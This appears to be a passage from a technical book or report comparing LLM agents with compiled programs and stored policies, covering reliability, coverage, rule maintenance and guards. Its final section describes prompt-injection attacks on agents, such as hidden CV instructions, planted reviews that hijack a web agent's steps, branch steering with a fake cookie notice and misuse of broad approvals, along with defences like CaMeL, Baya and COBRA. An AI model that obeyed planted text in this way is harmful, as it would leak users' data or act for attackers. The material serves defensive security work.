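But the rate of repeated errors can rise suddenly when the mix of cases changes. Suppose the refund desk's controller wrongly refuses every gift return, and gifts make up 5% of returns for most of the year but 40% in January. Its error rate then jumps from 5% to 40%, while the model that fails at random stays at 5%. A shop that measured both in October would have expected them to do equally well in January.

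### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, a fault in an ordinary trading program cost Knight Capital more than $460 million. Knight was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its regulator, the SEC, traced the loss to a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted (*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013).

Knight's program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. An old function in the program originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test the function again. In July 2012 Knight installed new code to replace the function and reused the setting that had once switched the old function on. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of eight servers.

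When the market opened, seven servers handled the orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused setting started the old function, which kept sending orders because it no longer counted completed trades. From 212 customer orders, the system made more than four million trades in about 45 minutes. While trying to stop it, Knight removed the new code from the seven working servers, which caused the same error on them.

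Knight's program repeated the same mistake at machine speed until people intervened, and a retry would only have added more trades. The failure also shows that the second premise can hold for each part of a system without holding for the whole. Each server may have been perfectly repeatable, but how an order was handled depended on which server received it.

Before the market opened, the program had sent 97 e-mails that mentioned the error. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The account in which the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but no program enforced it. The SEC also criticised Knight for not comparing the orders leaving the program with those entering it.

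The disaster shows that a controller needs a stop that doesn't depend on its own rules. At the refund desk, a separate program could halt all payments once the day's refunds exceed a fixed amount. This would limit the money lost, though it wouldn't find the faulty rule. One disaster can't show how often such programs fail, and an agent run by a language model could do similar damage if it had no limits.

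### Keeping the model and blocking forbidden actions

Fixed rules can also check a model's decisions instead of replacing them, as in Sterling's ledger system. Reddy and colleagues placed four small programs between the airline agent and the booking system. The programs compare each proposed change with the booking data and reject it if it breaks a rule. For example, one blocks cancellations that the fare conditions don't allow. The model receives the reason for the rejection and can try something else.

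With these checks, gpt-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and the share of tasks it solved in all five attempts rose from 8.0% to 26.0%. A repeat with new random seeds found almost the same gain in success rate. The stronger gpt-5.2 rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though nobody has repeated that test. The checks helped most on a task in which the customer lies to get a cancellation. Two models with the checks solved it in 16 of 16 attempts because the program uses the booking data rather than the customer's story. Versions without the checks solved it at most once in 16.

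The checks also make repeated errors. The baggage check was right only 2 of the 42 times it blocked an action, though the cancellation check was right all 161 times. A blocked model doesn't always recover. On one task, it kept getting the same rejection and failed all five attempts. Reddy and colleagues wrote the rules and tested them on the same 50 tasks, so the gain on new tasks could be smaller.

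*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) showed that a language model can write such checks from a company's policy. The checks cut the share of changes that broke airline policy from 66.3% to 2.6%. The total number of changes also fell, from 353 to 116, so the agent attempted much less.

Blocking can make an agent safer but less useful. In *PolicyGuide*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) tested fixed checks from another system, ToolGuard, with GPT 5.4 on the airline tasks. With the checks, the agent correctly handled requests it should refuse in 96.9% of attempts, up from 86.5%, but its success on changes that the policy allows fell from 43.3% to 21.2%. Its overall success rate fell from 64.0% to 57.5%, although the share of tasks it solved in all four attempts rose from 46% to 52%. Which version a shop would prefer depends on whether a wrong change does more harm than an unhelpful answer.

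Checks of this kind also can't make an agent take a step it has skipped. In an early telecom experiment, Vatsa and Eiers blocked only premature hand-offs, which raised Qwen's success rate by about 20 percentage points on one test set. Executing the whole procedure raised it by 37 to 67 points on three later test sets. Kang and colleagues addressed skipped steps by having a second model track the conversation on a map of the procedure and tell the agent what to do next. In telecom, this raised the share of tasks that GPT 5.4 solved in all four attempts from 19% to 61%. The second model can also make mistakes, so this method is less predictable than fixed rules.

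### How firmly to impose the procedure

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) compares several degrees of control over the same model. An agent managed a purchasing project while the user asked for steps out of order, cancelled some and repeated others. A project counted as successful only if the agent handled every request correctly. With thinking turned off, Qwen3-235B succeeded in 38% of projects when it had only the conversation. An accurate checklist raised this to 55%, explicit instructions at each turn to 84%, and a program that blocked wrong steps to 98%. The model often repeated finished steps even when the checklist marked them as done.

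At the highest level of control, the model's judgement hardly mattered. A simple program that tried to carry out every request scored 99% with the same blocking program in place. The blocking rules were in effect the policy, although the system still needed a model call at each turn to work out which step the user meant. When the model could think before each turn, the two strongest forms of control no longer differed significantly.

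Stricter control also made results worse when the program misjudged the situation. On PM-Bench, where the agent must recognise from ordinary text when a task is due, showing the record worked at least as well as blocking. For a smaller model, blocking gave worse results than the conversation alone.

A looser arrangement leaves every action to the model while a program tracks the model's place in the procedure. *Compile, Then Page* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) translates a benchmark's machine-readable procedures into short subroutines, such as one that checks whether a customer exists. A program tracks which subroutine is active, stores the results and shows the model only the current instructions. On 125 banking tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded 70.4% of the time with the benchmark's own text version of the procedure, 86.4% with the translated procedure and 92.8% when the program was added.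 With the program, it also correctly handled all 86 requests that it should have refused. The translation wasn't tested on procedures written in ordinary language.

The same bookkeeping made weaker models perform worse. GPT-4o-mini fell from 75.2% with the translated procedure to 48.8% when the program showed it one part at a time, often because it kept checking after it had finished the task. The program also records skipped steps but doesn't prevent them. Yu, Yin and colleagues still recommend a hard block in the tool itself for irreversible actions, such as a bank transfer.

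## What is lost in flexibility and generalisation

Only two of the 965 telecom test conversations reached a state that had not occurred in the controller's training. The fifth premise is that every deployment either has coverage close to 100% or detects the situations that aren't covered, where coverage is the share of situations for which the artifact specifies an appropriate action.

### Three ways to leave coverage

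Sometimes the state reader can't parse the input. If a customer sends the refund desk a photo of a broken kettle with no text, a reader built for written messages finds none of the three facts it needs. The desk can easily detect this if the reader can report that it found nothing, but a reader that must answer yes or no will return an answer without evidence for it.

Known facts can also occur in a new combination. Suppose the shop recalls a kettle because of a dangerous switch, and a customer returns one after 95 days, still in its sealed box. Every fact has a field: days = 95, faulty = yes, opened = no. But whoever wrote the rules assumed that people discover faults by using things. Rule 1 stops applying after 90 days, so rule 2 applies and the customer gets no refund for a product the shop has recalled. Because the kettle matches a rule, the fallback that sent the opened headphones to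 a clerk never runs.

Finally, a customer may want something the artifact has no terms for. Someone with an unopened red kettle, delivered ten days ago, asks to swap it for a blue one. The desk can refund or refuse, but not exchange. The facts fit rule 3, so it gives a refund to a customer who still wanted a kettle. The shop could add exchanges to the artifact, but it can't do this for every goal. Some tasks, like the SymPy repairs, are too varied, and others get their steps from text that someone else will write later, such as a supplier's e-mail. The telecom faults missing from the training data were an easier case, since the guide already listed checks for them.

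### Compiled AI on clean queries and bad scans

Compiled AI shows how much depends on the kind of input. Trooskens and colleagues, most of whom work for a company that builds such systems, published it in April 2026. A person first writes a specification of the workflow. A program selects a tested template, which already handles things like database access and retries, and Claude Opus 4.5 fills in the business logic, usually 20 to 50 lines of code. The result must pass four stages before deployment:

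1. *Security.* Scanning tools look for dangerous code, such as a database query that an outsider could alter.
2. *Syntax.* Other tools check that the code is well formed and that its data types match.
3. *Execution.* The code runs on test inputs in an isolated environment.
4. *Accuracy.* A program compares the outputs with known correct answers.

If a stage fails, the model receives the errors and tries again.

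The first test used 400 queries from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard. For each query, the system had to choose the right function and fill in its arguments. It succeeded on 384 (96%). In the 16 failures, the programs passed the syntax and execution stages but returned wrong values, and only the comparison with correct answers caught them before deployment.

Trooskens and colleagues report that every program that passed was 100% reliable in use. However, they count 16 failures in 400 compilations, so each query apparently got its own program. A deterministic program that answers a query correctly once will keep answering it correctly. To measure coverage, they would have had to run each program on queries its author had not seen. The test is better evidence of repeatability, which was 100% for the programs and 95% for the model at temperature zero.

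Writing a program took 9,600 tokens, while asking the model directly took 552 tokens per query:

9,600 / 552 ≈ 17.4

The program therefore uses fewer tokens from the eighteenth use onwards. This count excludes the work of writing the specification and the correct answers. A request that turns up only five times takes fewer tokens if a model handles it, so an artifact compiled only to save tokens will always leave out some rare requests.

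The second test used 5,680 invoices, many of them badly scanned, from hundreds of vendors with different layouts.

| Method | Key fields correct | Line items correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed text patterns | 20.3% | 59.7% |
| Compiled program with bounded model calls | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| Model alone | 80.0% | 74.5% |

On key fields, such as the invoice number and the total, the fixed patterns were 59.7 percentage points behind the program with bounded calls. (The paper's text gives the gap as 80 points, which contradicts its table.) The patterns found only 10.1% of customer names and 9.2% of amounts, probably because these can take many forms and appear almost anywhere on an invoice.

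Running the steps in a fixed order did not reduce accuracy here. The program with bounded calls matched the model on key fields and beat it on line items. Nearly all the lost flexibility was in reading the documents, and a bounded call restored it. But even then one key field in five was wrong, and any rule that uses those fields will be working from the same errors.

Neither test included a request with a new goal. Trooskens and colleagues recommend an ordinary agent for tasks whose steps aren't known in advance.

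### Do programs generalise better than neural networks?

Gaps in coverage would matter less if stored policies generalised well, that is, if they also worked in situations unlike those in training. Some researchers have argued that policies written as programs generalise better than neural networks. Part of their evidence came from TORCS, a car-racing simulator in which the driving programs of Verma and colleagues completed laps on unfamiliar tracks where the networks crashed.

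Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected a simpler reason, that the programs drove more slowly. During training, the networks earned this reward at each moment:

β · V · cos θ − |V · sin θ| − V · |d|

Here V is the car's speed, θ the angle between the car and the track, and d the distance from the centre line. The first term rewards progress along the track, and the others penalise moving sideways and straying from the centre. Rajabpour and colleagues lowered β from 1 to 0.5, which made speed less valuable, and trained new networks.

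The average lap on the easier training track slowed from 54 to 77 seconds, but of the 13 networks that could drive it, 76% could now also complete one unfamiliar track and 69% another. On a harder set of tracks, all four networks that had learned the training track completed both new ones. However, 17 of the 30 networks trained on the easier track and 11 of the 15 trained on the harder one never learned their training track, whereas the three programs in the original study completed every track.

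In Karel, a grid world with a simple robot, the programs could sense only the cells next to the robot, while one of the competing networks received the whole grid. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a small network the same narrow view as the programs, plus its own last action. After training on grids at most 12 cells wide, it scored perfectly on four of five tasks on grids 100 cells wide, while the programs did so on two. On another task, the programs' score fell from 0.81 to 0.21 as the grid grew, so writing a policy as a program did not guarantee that it would generalise to larger grids.

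In a parking task, the policies had to get a car out of a parking space, and the test spaces were tighter than those in training. The programs' success rate fell from 26% in training to 16% in testing, and the networks' fell from 86% to 18%. However, two of the 30 programs handled all 100 test positions, while none of the 15 networks did. A developer who can test many candidates and deploy the best one would therefore choose a program here, even though the programs did slightly worse on average.

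Rajabpour and colleagues agree that some tasks favour programs. They built a maze with wide open spaces, where following a wall doesn't work. A language model wrote a program that searches outwards from the start and keeps a queue of places still to visit. The program solved every test maze, including ones five times as wide as those in training, while the networks scored about 0.1 out of 1 at both sizes. The comparison isn't quite even, because the program assumes the agent can jump between distant cells.

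*Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, a later version of this work, reduces the dispute to whether this kind of policy can express a solution that generalises and whether the training method can find it.

Whether a policy can cover new problems often depends on what it refers to. *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) points out that a policy that picks actions by name, such as "put block A on block B", can't cover a problem with different blocks. The paper instead uses a neural network that works on relations between objects. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) compared two readable forms of policy and found that rules about relations carried over to larger versions of a game about fetching a key to open a door, but a decision tree based on coordinates did not. In continuous control, where the inputs are numbers with no such relations, decision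 trees did better than the rules.

A language model may also fail to find a good policy. In *COvolve* (2026), a language model consistently failed to write policies directly for the hardest environments and had to work up to them through easier ones. Newer models with more information do much better. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (2026), Zhang, Cui and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra read the source code of games and control tasks. The programs it wrote matched or beat policies from reinforcement learning, the usual trial-and-error training, after far less practice, and they ran without model calls. The test used random starting conditions that the model had not seen, which makes it cleaner than Kintsugi's. But the model had read the code of the environments it was tested on, and a shop has no such code for how its customers behave.

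This suggests that the choice of facts matters more than whether the policy is a program. Leaving facts out of the state helps a rule generalise unless those facts matter to the decision. Rule 2 works for both kettles and headphones because it refers only to days since delivery. The state leaves out the product, the season and the customer's tone, so the rule can't pick up accidental patterns in them. But the state also leaves out who caused the damage, so no rule can deal with the customer who dropped the kettle.

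The networks in most of these comparisons were trained for one task, so the results don't show how stored rules would compare with a large language model. A language model has been trained on text about recalls and exchanges, so it would probably recognise both of the shop's problem cases without anyone preparing it for them. On WebShop, even small trained models beat the rule base.

### XCON's 6,200 rules

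Coverage also shrinks over time if nobody maintains the artifact. The best-documented case is XCON, the expert system that configured computers for Digital Equipment Corporation. Customers could combine so many components that most of the systems Digital sold were one of a kind. Before XCON, technical editors checked each order for parts that were missing or would not work together.

According to a university lecture page, *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95 to 98% accuracy and saved Digital an estimated $25 million a year. But over seven years it grew to 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year. Wright (1993), which describes a configuration system at another company, cites Digital's estimate that 40 to 50% of the product knowledge changed annually.

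Changing half of XCON's 6,200 rules each year meant 3,100 changes, or about 12 every working day. The system became steadily harder to change, even while its performance remained satisfactory. Digital eventually developed a new rule language, RIME, and began rewriting XCON in it to make maintenance easier.

The old rules still configured the old machines as well as before, but Digital kept releasing new machines, and without new rules the system would not have covered orders for them. A refund desk's work changes more slowly, but shops also add products, revise their terms and have to follow new consumer laws.

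### When a model writes the repairs

Writing rules with a language model is cheap. If each of XCON's 3,100 yearly changes took as many tokens as one of Trooskens and colleagues' programs, a year's changes would take about 30 million tokens. At $75 per million, the higher of the two prices they quote, that would cost about $2,200. The comparison is rough, because changing one rule among thousands is a different job from writing a short function, but the order of magnitude suggests that writing would no longer be the main expense.

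Someone still has to decide what the new rule should do and check how it interacts with the others. The tests also go out of date when the rules change. If the shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14, a test that expects a refund on day 20 is now wrong, and an acceptance gate like Kintsugi's would reject the correct edit until somebody updated the test bank. With half the rules changing every year, keeping the tests correct could become a large part of the work the model was supposed to remove.

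Someone must also notice that a change is needed. An agent that calls a language model is more likely to notice, because it often looks things up as it works. In one task that El Yadouni and Li compiled with TraceCompiler, an agent requested money through a payment app. Many of its 34 calls only read the app's documentation. The compiled workflow omits these and needs 11 calls. But if the app later changes how it accepts requests, an agent would read the new documentation and adapt, while the workflow could keep doing the wrong thing without an error message. El Yadouni and Li acknowledge this risk. They have no monitoring for such changes and haven't measured how long a workflow stays valid.

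### Recognising an unfamiliar case

The simplest way to detect an unfamiliar case is to keep a list of states that occurred in past requests and hand over any case whose state isn't on it. At the refund desk, this would catch the recalled kettle if nobody had returned a sealed, faulty item so late before. The shop would have to group the days into ranges, because otherwise day 95 and day 96 would count as different states and the clerk would receive far too many requests. The list would miss the customer who wants a blue kettle, because an unopened, working item after ten days is one of the most common states.

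To catch that request, the desk has to examine the message itself. A *guard* measures how far a new message x is from the messages on record. Let s(x) be its distance to the nearest one, from 0 for identical wording to 1 for nothing in common. The shop then needs a threshold τ above which a message counts as unfamiliar. *Conformal calibration* is a standard way to set it. The shop takes n further messages that the controller should handle, computes their distances, sorts them from smallest to largest, and uses the one at position k:

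k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

τ = s₍ₖ₎

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up, and α is the share of familiar messages that the shop is willing to hand over needlessly. If a new message comes from the same source as the calibration messages, it passes the guard with probability at least 1 − α.

Take nine calibration messages with these distances:

0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70

With α = 0.2, k = ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, so τ = 0.55. If the request for a blue kettle has a distance of 0.60, it goes to a clerk. Lowering α to 0.1 gives k = 9 and τ = 0.70, so the same request gets through and the desk wrongly issues a refund. Raising α to 0.4 gives k = 6 and τ = 0.35.

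A larger α therefore makes the guard stricter but takes more of the clerks' time. Out of 10,000 familiar requests a month, a shop should expect to hand over up to about 1,000 at α = 0.1 and 4,000 at α = 0.4. The guarantee limits only these needless handovers, not the number of unfamiliar messages the guard misses, because a message about something new can use the same words as an old one.

El Yadouni and Li describe PreAct, a system that replays a recorded computer task and checks at each step that the screen looks as expected before continuing. If it doesn't, an agent takes over. Salesforce advises customers of its Agentforce product to use fixed logic by default, and the product calls a model when that logic can't resolve a request. In Salesforce's example of a bank transfer, code enforces the transfer limit, and a model discusses alternatives with a customer who has exceeded it. Calling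 a model when the fixed logic can't resolve a request works for the headphones, which match no rule, but not for a request that matches the wrong rule.

### Learning from the cases handed over

Cases that the controller hands over can also be used to build the next version of the artifact. In *AUTO*, Jaber and Jaber (2026) built a system that does this automatically. Auto records an agent's decisions and compiles them into small programs or decision trees. A conformal guard compares the wording of each new input with that of the recorded inputs. Familiar inputs go to the compiled program and the rest go to a model, whose answers Auto records. After eight new distinct inputs, Auto compiles again, and the new version replaces the old one only if it passes a gate.

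Jaber and Jaber tested this on a stream of 300 support tickets, in which new categories appeared at three points. They varied the guard and the fallback model.

| α | Fallback | Tickets the program answered | Program's answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | A general model | 272 | 48.9% |
| 0.4 | A general model | 194 | 28.4% |
| 0.4 | The original agent | 253 | 53.8% |

With the loose guard, almost half of the program's answers were wrong, even though it appeared to be working and answered most tickets at almost no cost. For example, it labelled security problems as bugs 32 times because it had learned its labels before security tickets existed.

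The stricter guard reduced the errors, but the system then stopped learning. The general model produced labels that the gate didn't allow, so the gate rejected three new versions in a row.

With the original agent as the fallback, the gate accepted all three new versions. The cost per ticket fell from 59 millionths of a dollar to about two, and the program gave the agent's answer on 96.9% of inputs already on record. Jaber and Jaber treat this run as the successful one, but it was the worst of the three by the measure they apply to the other two. The stream had six categories and the agent knew only three, so the program learned to mislabel tickets from the rest.

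Recompiling can therefore extend coverage only to cases the fallback answers correctly. A clerk would have known that a security problem isn't a bug, but would cost more than a model and couldn't answer in a second.

The last change in the stream shows how a weak guard can also prevent repairs. The new tickets were about fraud but used the same vocabulary as earlier billing tickets. The guard let most of them through, so Auto never collected the eight new inputs it needed to compile again. In a separate test with five deliberately unfamiliar tickets, the guard let through two or three, depending on how it measured similarity. For another task it stopped all five. These samples are tiny, and Jaber and Jaber designed the tickets themselves, so the exact rates are weak evidence about real traffic. They expect comparing meanings instead of wording to help.

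El Yadouni and Li's TraceCompiler deals with uncertainty earlier, by sometimes not compiling a workflow. In one set of recordings, an agent looked up songs from a to-do list and changed a playlist. The recordings didn't show whether it had added or removed the songs, so TraceCompiler produced no workflow.

It did compile the money requests, from three recordings. To test the workflow on a new case, El Yadouni and Li limited it to the paths found in two of the recordings and ran it on the third. They did this three times, with seven checks each time. Two runs passed every check. In the other run, the recipient was in the phone's contacts but not among the payment app's friends, and neither of the two recordings used for the workflow included a search of the contacts. The workflow stopped without requesting any money.

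The program passed 15 of 21 checks. All six failures came from the run that stopped, which had seven checks, although stopping was the right response because the program had never seen the necessary step. Three recordings are very little evidence, and the researchers wrote the code that interpreted each request by hand. Still, a wrong guess would have sent a stranger a request for money, and a workflow that can stop is better suited to such a task than one that always picks the closest match.

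### A misread input that looks familiar

All these methods look for unfamiliar cases. They don't help with a familiar case that the state reader misreads, and an example from Trooskens and colleagues shows how that can happen. A health insurer has to decide whether to pay for a GLP-1 drug, a medicine for diabetes and obesity. A model reads the patient's chart and fills in four fields: whether the patient has type 2 diabetes, a blood-sugar measure called A1c, the body mass index (BMI), and whether earlier treatments failed. The controller then applies three rules in order:

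1. If the patient has type 2 diabetes, approve.
2. If the BMI is at least 30 and earlier treatments failed, approve.
3. Otherwise, deny.

If the A1c value lies outside the range from 3 to 20, the case goes to a person.

Suppose a patient doesn't have diabetes, but her chart mentions that her mother has type 2 diabetes, and the model records diabetes = yes. A range check can't catch this error, so the controller approves the drug and gives a diabetes diagnosis as the reason. Requiring the model to quote the chart word for word might not catch it either, because the chart does contain the words "type 2 diabetes". Suppose another patient has a BMI of 31 and has tried other treatments without success, but the model misreads the BMI as 21. That is also a normal value, and the insurer refuses to pay.

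The published compiled program also doesn't check that BMI is between 10 and 100, although the specification requires it. The program checks only the A1c value, which none of the rules use. If a lost decimal point turned a BMI of 21.0 into 210, rule 2 would count it as at least 30. The step that extracts the fields might check BMI separately, but the listing doesn't include such a check.

A model agent can also misread a chart, but it keeps the original text in its context and may detect the mistake later, for example when the list of medicines contains nothing for diabetes. The controller has only the four fields, and its rules cannot correct an error in them.

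Such errors can easily outnumber the ones a guard is meant to prevent. Suppose the refund desk receives 10,000 requests a month, of which 300 are unfamiliar. A good guard catches 270 of them and lets 30 through. If the state reader misreads just 1% of the other 9,700, that adds 97 wrong states. Even a perfect guard would remove only the 30, which is less than a quarter of the 127 total errors.

The shop can let the state reader answer "unclear" as well as yes or no, and send unclear messages to a clerk. In the insurance example, the diabetes field accepts only true or false. The shop can also take facts from a second source where one exists. The order database is more reliable than the customer's memory for the delivery date, and an insurer could compare the diagnosis with the patient's prescriptions. For facts that only the customer knows, the desk can confirm its reading with the customer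 before acting: "You are reporting that the item arrived damaged. Is that correct?"

None of this shows how often the reader is wrong. To measure that, someone has to compare a random sample of messages with the recorded states, including requests that showed no sign of trouble. If a clerk checks 200 a month and finds no mistakes, the rule of three puts the rate of misreadings below about 1.5%. At 10,000 requests a month, that could still mean 150 misread requests.

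## How the attack surface changes

A customer who wants an undeserved refund may word a message to make the state reader misread it. The sixth premise is that a stored policy gives such people fewer openings. A system's openings form its *attack surface*, which the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines as the set of points where an attacker can try to enter the system, affect it or extract data from it.

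### Why planted text works

An agent's prompt mixes its owner's instructions with text from other people, such as e-mails and product reviews. In a prompt injection, one of those people plants text that the model treats as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. An applicant hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve the application, and the model may do so.

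SQL injection is an older attack in which someone types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent it with *parameterised queries*, which pass the field's contents to the database only as data. Language models have no such separation, because they predict the next token from all the preceding text, whoever wrote it. David C therefore thinks that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and recommends using ordinary programs to limit what the model can do if an injection succeeds.

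Developers also train models to resist planted text and build filters to detect it, but attackers adapt. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, cites experiments in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences. Even a defence that stops 99% of attempts is weak against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.01, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

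1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

This is why Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, calls 99% a failing grade in security.

### Hijacked steps and corrupted data

*Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (Piet, Chow et al., 2026) gives the example of a shopper who asks an agent to put the best noise-cancelling headphones under $200 in the cart. The agent has to look at product pages, where anyone can write a review. If the agent chooses each step after reading a page, text planted in a review could make it open the account settings and send the shopper's data to a stranger. The paper calls this *control-flow hijacking* because the attacker changes the sequence of actions.

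Now suppose a fixed program does the shopping. It fetches the list of headphones, drops everything that costs $200 or more, has a language model rate each pair from its reviews, and adds the best-rated pair to the cart. No review can make this program open the account settings, because it has no such step. But a planted review can still make the model give a poor pair a high rating, and the program will then choose that pair. In this kind of attack, called *outcome manipulation*, the attacker corrupts the data the program uses but doesn't change its steps. The damage is limited because ordinary code compares the prices, so the shopper won't end up with a $2,000 pair.

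If the program ranks the headphones by their average star rating instead, no model reads the reviews and planted instructions have no effect. A seller can still post fake five-star ratings to get a shopper to buy bad headphones. Piet and colleagues don't count this as an attack on the agent, because it would fool a human shopper too.

### Baya writes its program first

Baya, the web agent that writes a new program for each task, uses this defence. Chow and colleagues first prepared a description of each website by hand, listing the operations an agent may need, with their inputs, results, side effects and possible errors. One operation, for example, takes a search phrase and returns matching products with their prices and ratings.

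A language model then receives the user's request and this description, but has no access to the website or the rest of the internet. It writes a Python program and tests it on made-up responses. A separate engine runs the program on the live site only after these tests.

If the program fails, the model can rewrite it up to three times. An error message that quoted a review could let planted text back in while the model rewrites the code. The engine therefore returns only restricted diagnostics, such as the name of a missing field, and no content from the site.

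Chow and colleagues compared Baya with two agents that choose one step at a time. They used 581 tasks on copies of four websites: a shop, the shop's administration pages, a forum and the programming site GitLab. To test security, they ran 84 attacks on the forum and GitLab. The results are averages over three language models, except for time and cost.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Attacks that influenced the agent | Seconds per task | Cost per task |
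|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baya | 77.8% | 0% | 327 | $0.70 |
| Step by step, with browser and site descriptions | 66.7% | 16.2% | 87 | $0.34 |
| Step by step, with browser only | 55.1% | 25.5% | 60 | $0.16 |

The attack figures count every case in which planted text influenced what the agent did along the way. Attackers reached their goal in only one of the 12 combinations of step-by-step agent, model and website, and there in two of 36 attacks (5.6%). The measured difference in actual harm is therefore small. Baya's design is better evidence in its favor, because the model that writes the program never sees the planted text.

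The step-by-step agent with site descriptions had the same information about the sites as Baya, so the descriptions alone don't explain Baya's higher success rate. But Baya used about twice as many tokens and could rewrite a failed program, while the two other agents had to stop after 30 steps. Baya's lead over the better of those two was 22.9 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.6 but 2.4 with GPT-5.6 Luna. Some tasks are easier on the page. For example, a person can reorder an item with one click, while Baya's program has to find the old order, create a cart, add the item and fill in the address and payment details.

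Baya's extra time goes mostly into writing and testing the program, so reusing programs would save much of it.

### Which tasks allow a fixed program

Chow and colleagues use three classes of task, which they took from Piet and colleagues:

- *Safe*: a program can do the whole task without a language model, such as adding the highest-rated headphones under $200 to a cart.
- *Safe with Influence*: the steps are fixed, but a model has to interpret some text, such as reviews that need summarising. Planted text can distort the result but can't add a step.
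- *Replan-Needed*: the steps themselves come from the text, as when a user asks an agent to read incoming e-mails and do whatever they ask.

Piet and colleagues sorted the 860 tasks of WebArena, the benchmark from which Baya's tasks come. They judged 81% to be Safe, 19% to be Safe with Influence and none to need replanning. They didn't run an agent, and they assumed that every site had a complete and trustworthy API, but the forum's API covered only 33% of the forum tasks. The benchmark also consists mostly of well-defined requests, so it gives little evidence of how often real users' requests would need replanning.

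When Baya ran its programs, no web content reached a language model in 616 of 627 executions (98.2%). The other 11 used a model for jobs such as classifying reviews. Another 105 programs used a fixed text matcher, which compares spellings. The matcher can't follow planted instructions, but it can miss a complaint that a reviewer words differently.

Baya doesn't protect against outcome manipulation, false information or attempts to overload the system, and it assumes the website's operator is honest. It also relies on the hand-built interface being trustworthy. Building the interface automatically would save a lot of labour but create a new opening for attackers. As Piet and colleagues warn, a model that explores a site to describe it also reads the reviews there. Planted text could make the model add a hidden request to a function that every later program uses.

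### CaMeL tracks where data came from

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in 2025, is the forerunner of such designs and protects some of the data that Baya leaves exposed. According to Willison, it builds on his 2023 proposal to use two models. A *privileged* model plans the task and can use tools, but receives only the user's request. A *quarantined* model reads untrusted text but can't use tools.

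This separation alone isn't enough. Suppose a user asks the system to send Bob a document he requested, and Bob's address is in meeting notes. If an attacker has planted text in the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The program then follows its plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker.

CaMeL tags each piece of data with its source and who may read it. The program that runs the plan copies these tags to any data derived from the original, so an address extracted from untrusted notes is also untrusted. Before sending an e-mail, the program checks that the recipient is trusted. If the recipient isn't, the program can ask the user to approve the message.

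Someone has to write these rules and keep them up to date, and people who get too many approval requests start agreeing to everything. An approval can also be recorded too broadly. In one of Dongol's examples, a user approves a reply, but the system records only that the agent may send one message. Planted text can then make the agent use up that permission by sending private data before the reply goes out. Approving the exact wording prevents this, although an attacker who can time the messages may still learn a little.

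A program can also leak data while following its plan. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes a loop that fetches a web page *n* times, where *n* is a secret number. Anyone who can read the page's access log can count the visits and learn the number.

### Steering a plan into the wrong branch

Programs often have to act differently depending on what they find, and this gives attackers another way in. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applied CaMeL's design to agents that operate a computer from screenshots. The planner can't see the screen, so it writes about 40 branches per task in advance, such as "if there is a cookie notice, close it". The researchers made an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice, and the agent clicked it and landed on the attacker's site. They call this *branch steering*. The attack needed no new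 step because the click was already part of the plan. Having a second model check the screen didn't reliably stop it without also blocking genuine notices.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) adds limits to each branch. Its system, COBRA, decides which sites, operations and values each branch may use before it reads any page. A separate program then checks every request the agent sends. In tests, branch steering worked in 94.4% of attacks on a step-by-step agent, 89.5% on an agent with only a fixed plan and 0% on COBRA. On tasks without attacks, COBRA kept 97% of the fixed-plan agent's success. An attack counted as successful if the harmful action broke the limits in force, so the 0% shows that COBRA enforces its limits, but not that a planner will always choose the right ones.

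COBRA needs a description of the site to set good limits. Without one, it could only restrict which sites the agent contacted, and in a separate benchmark, all 14 attacks that misused a permitted site succeeded. None succeeded once COBRA had a list of the site's operations. Even then, COBRA can't check values that appear only on the screen, such as the total price when an order request contains only item numbers.

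The protection can also make an agent less capable. On 361 computer tasks with up to five attempts each, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0% when it worked step by step and 38.8% when it filled both roles in COBRA.

### When the customer is the attacker

Baya and CaMeL treat the person making the request as trusted. That is reasonable for a personal assistant, but the refund desk's requests come from people who may want to cheat it. If the desk wrote a new program for each message, customers would influence what the program did. With a stored policy, the shop sets the rules beforehand and customers supply only data.

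If customers fill in a form, prompt injection can't affect the decision, because no model reads their words. If a model reads their messages, planted text still couldn't make the desk pay twice the price, because no rule does that. But it could make the model record faulty = yes, which could get the attacker an ordinary refund, and that is probably what they want.

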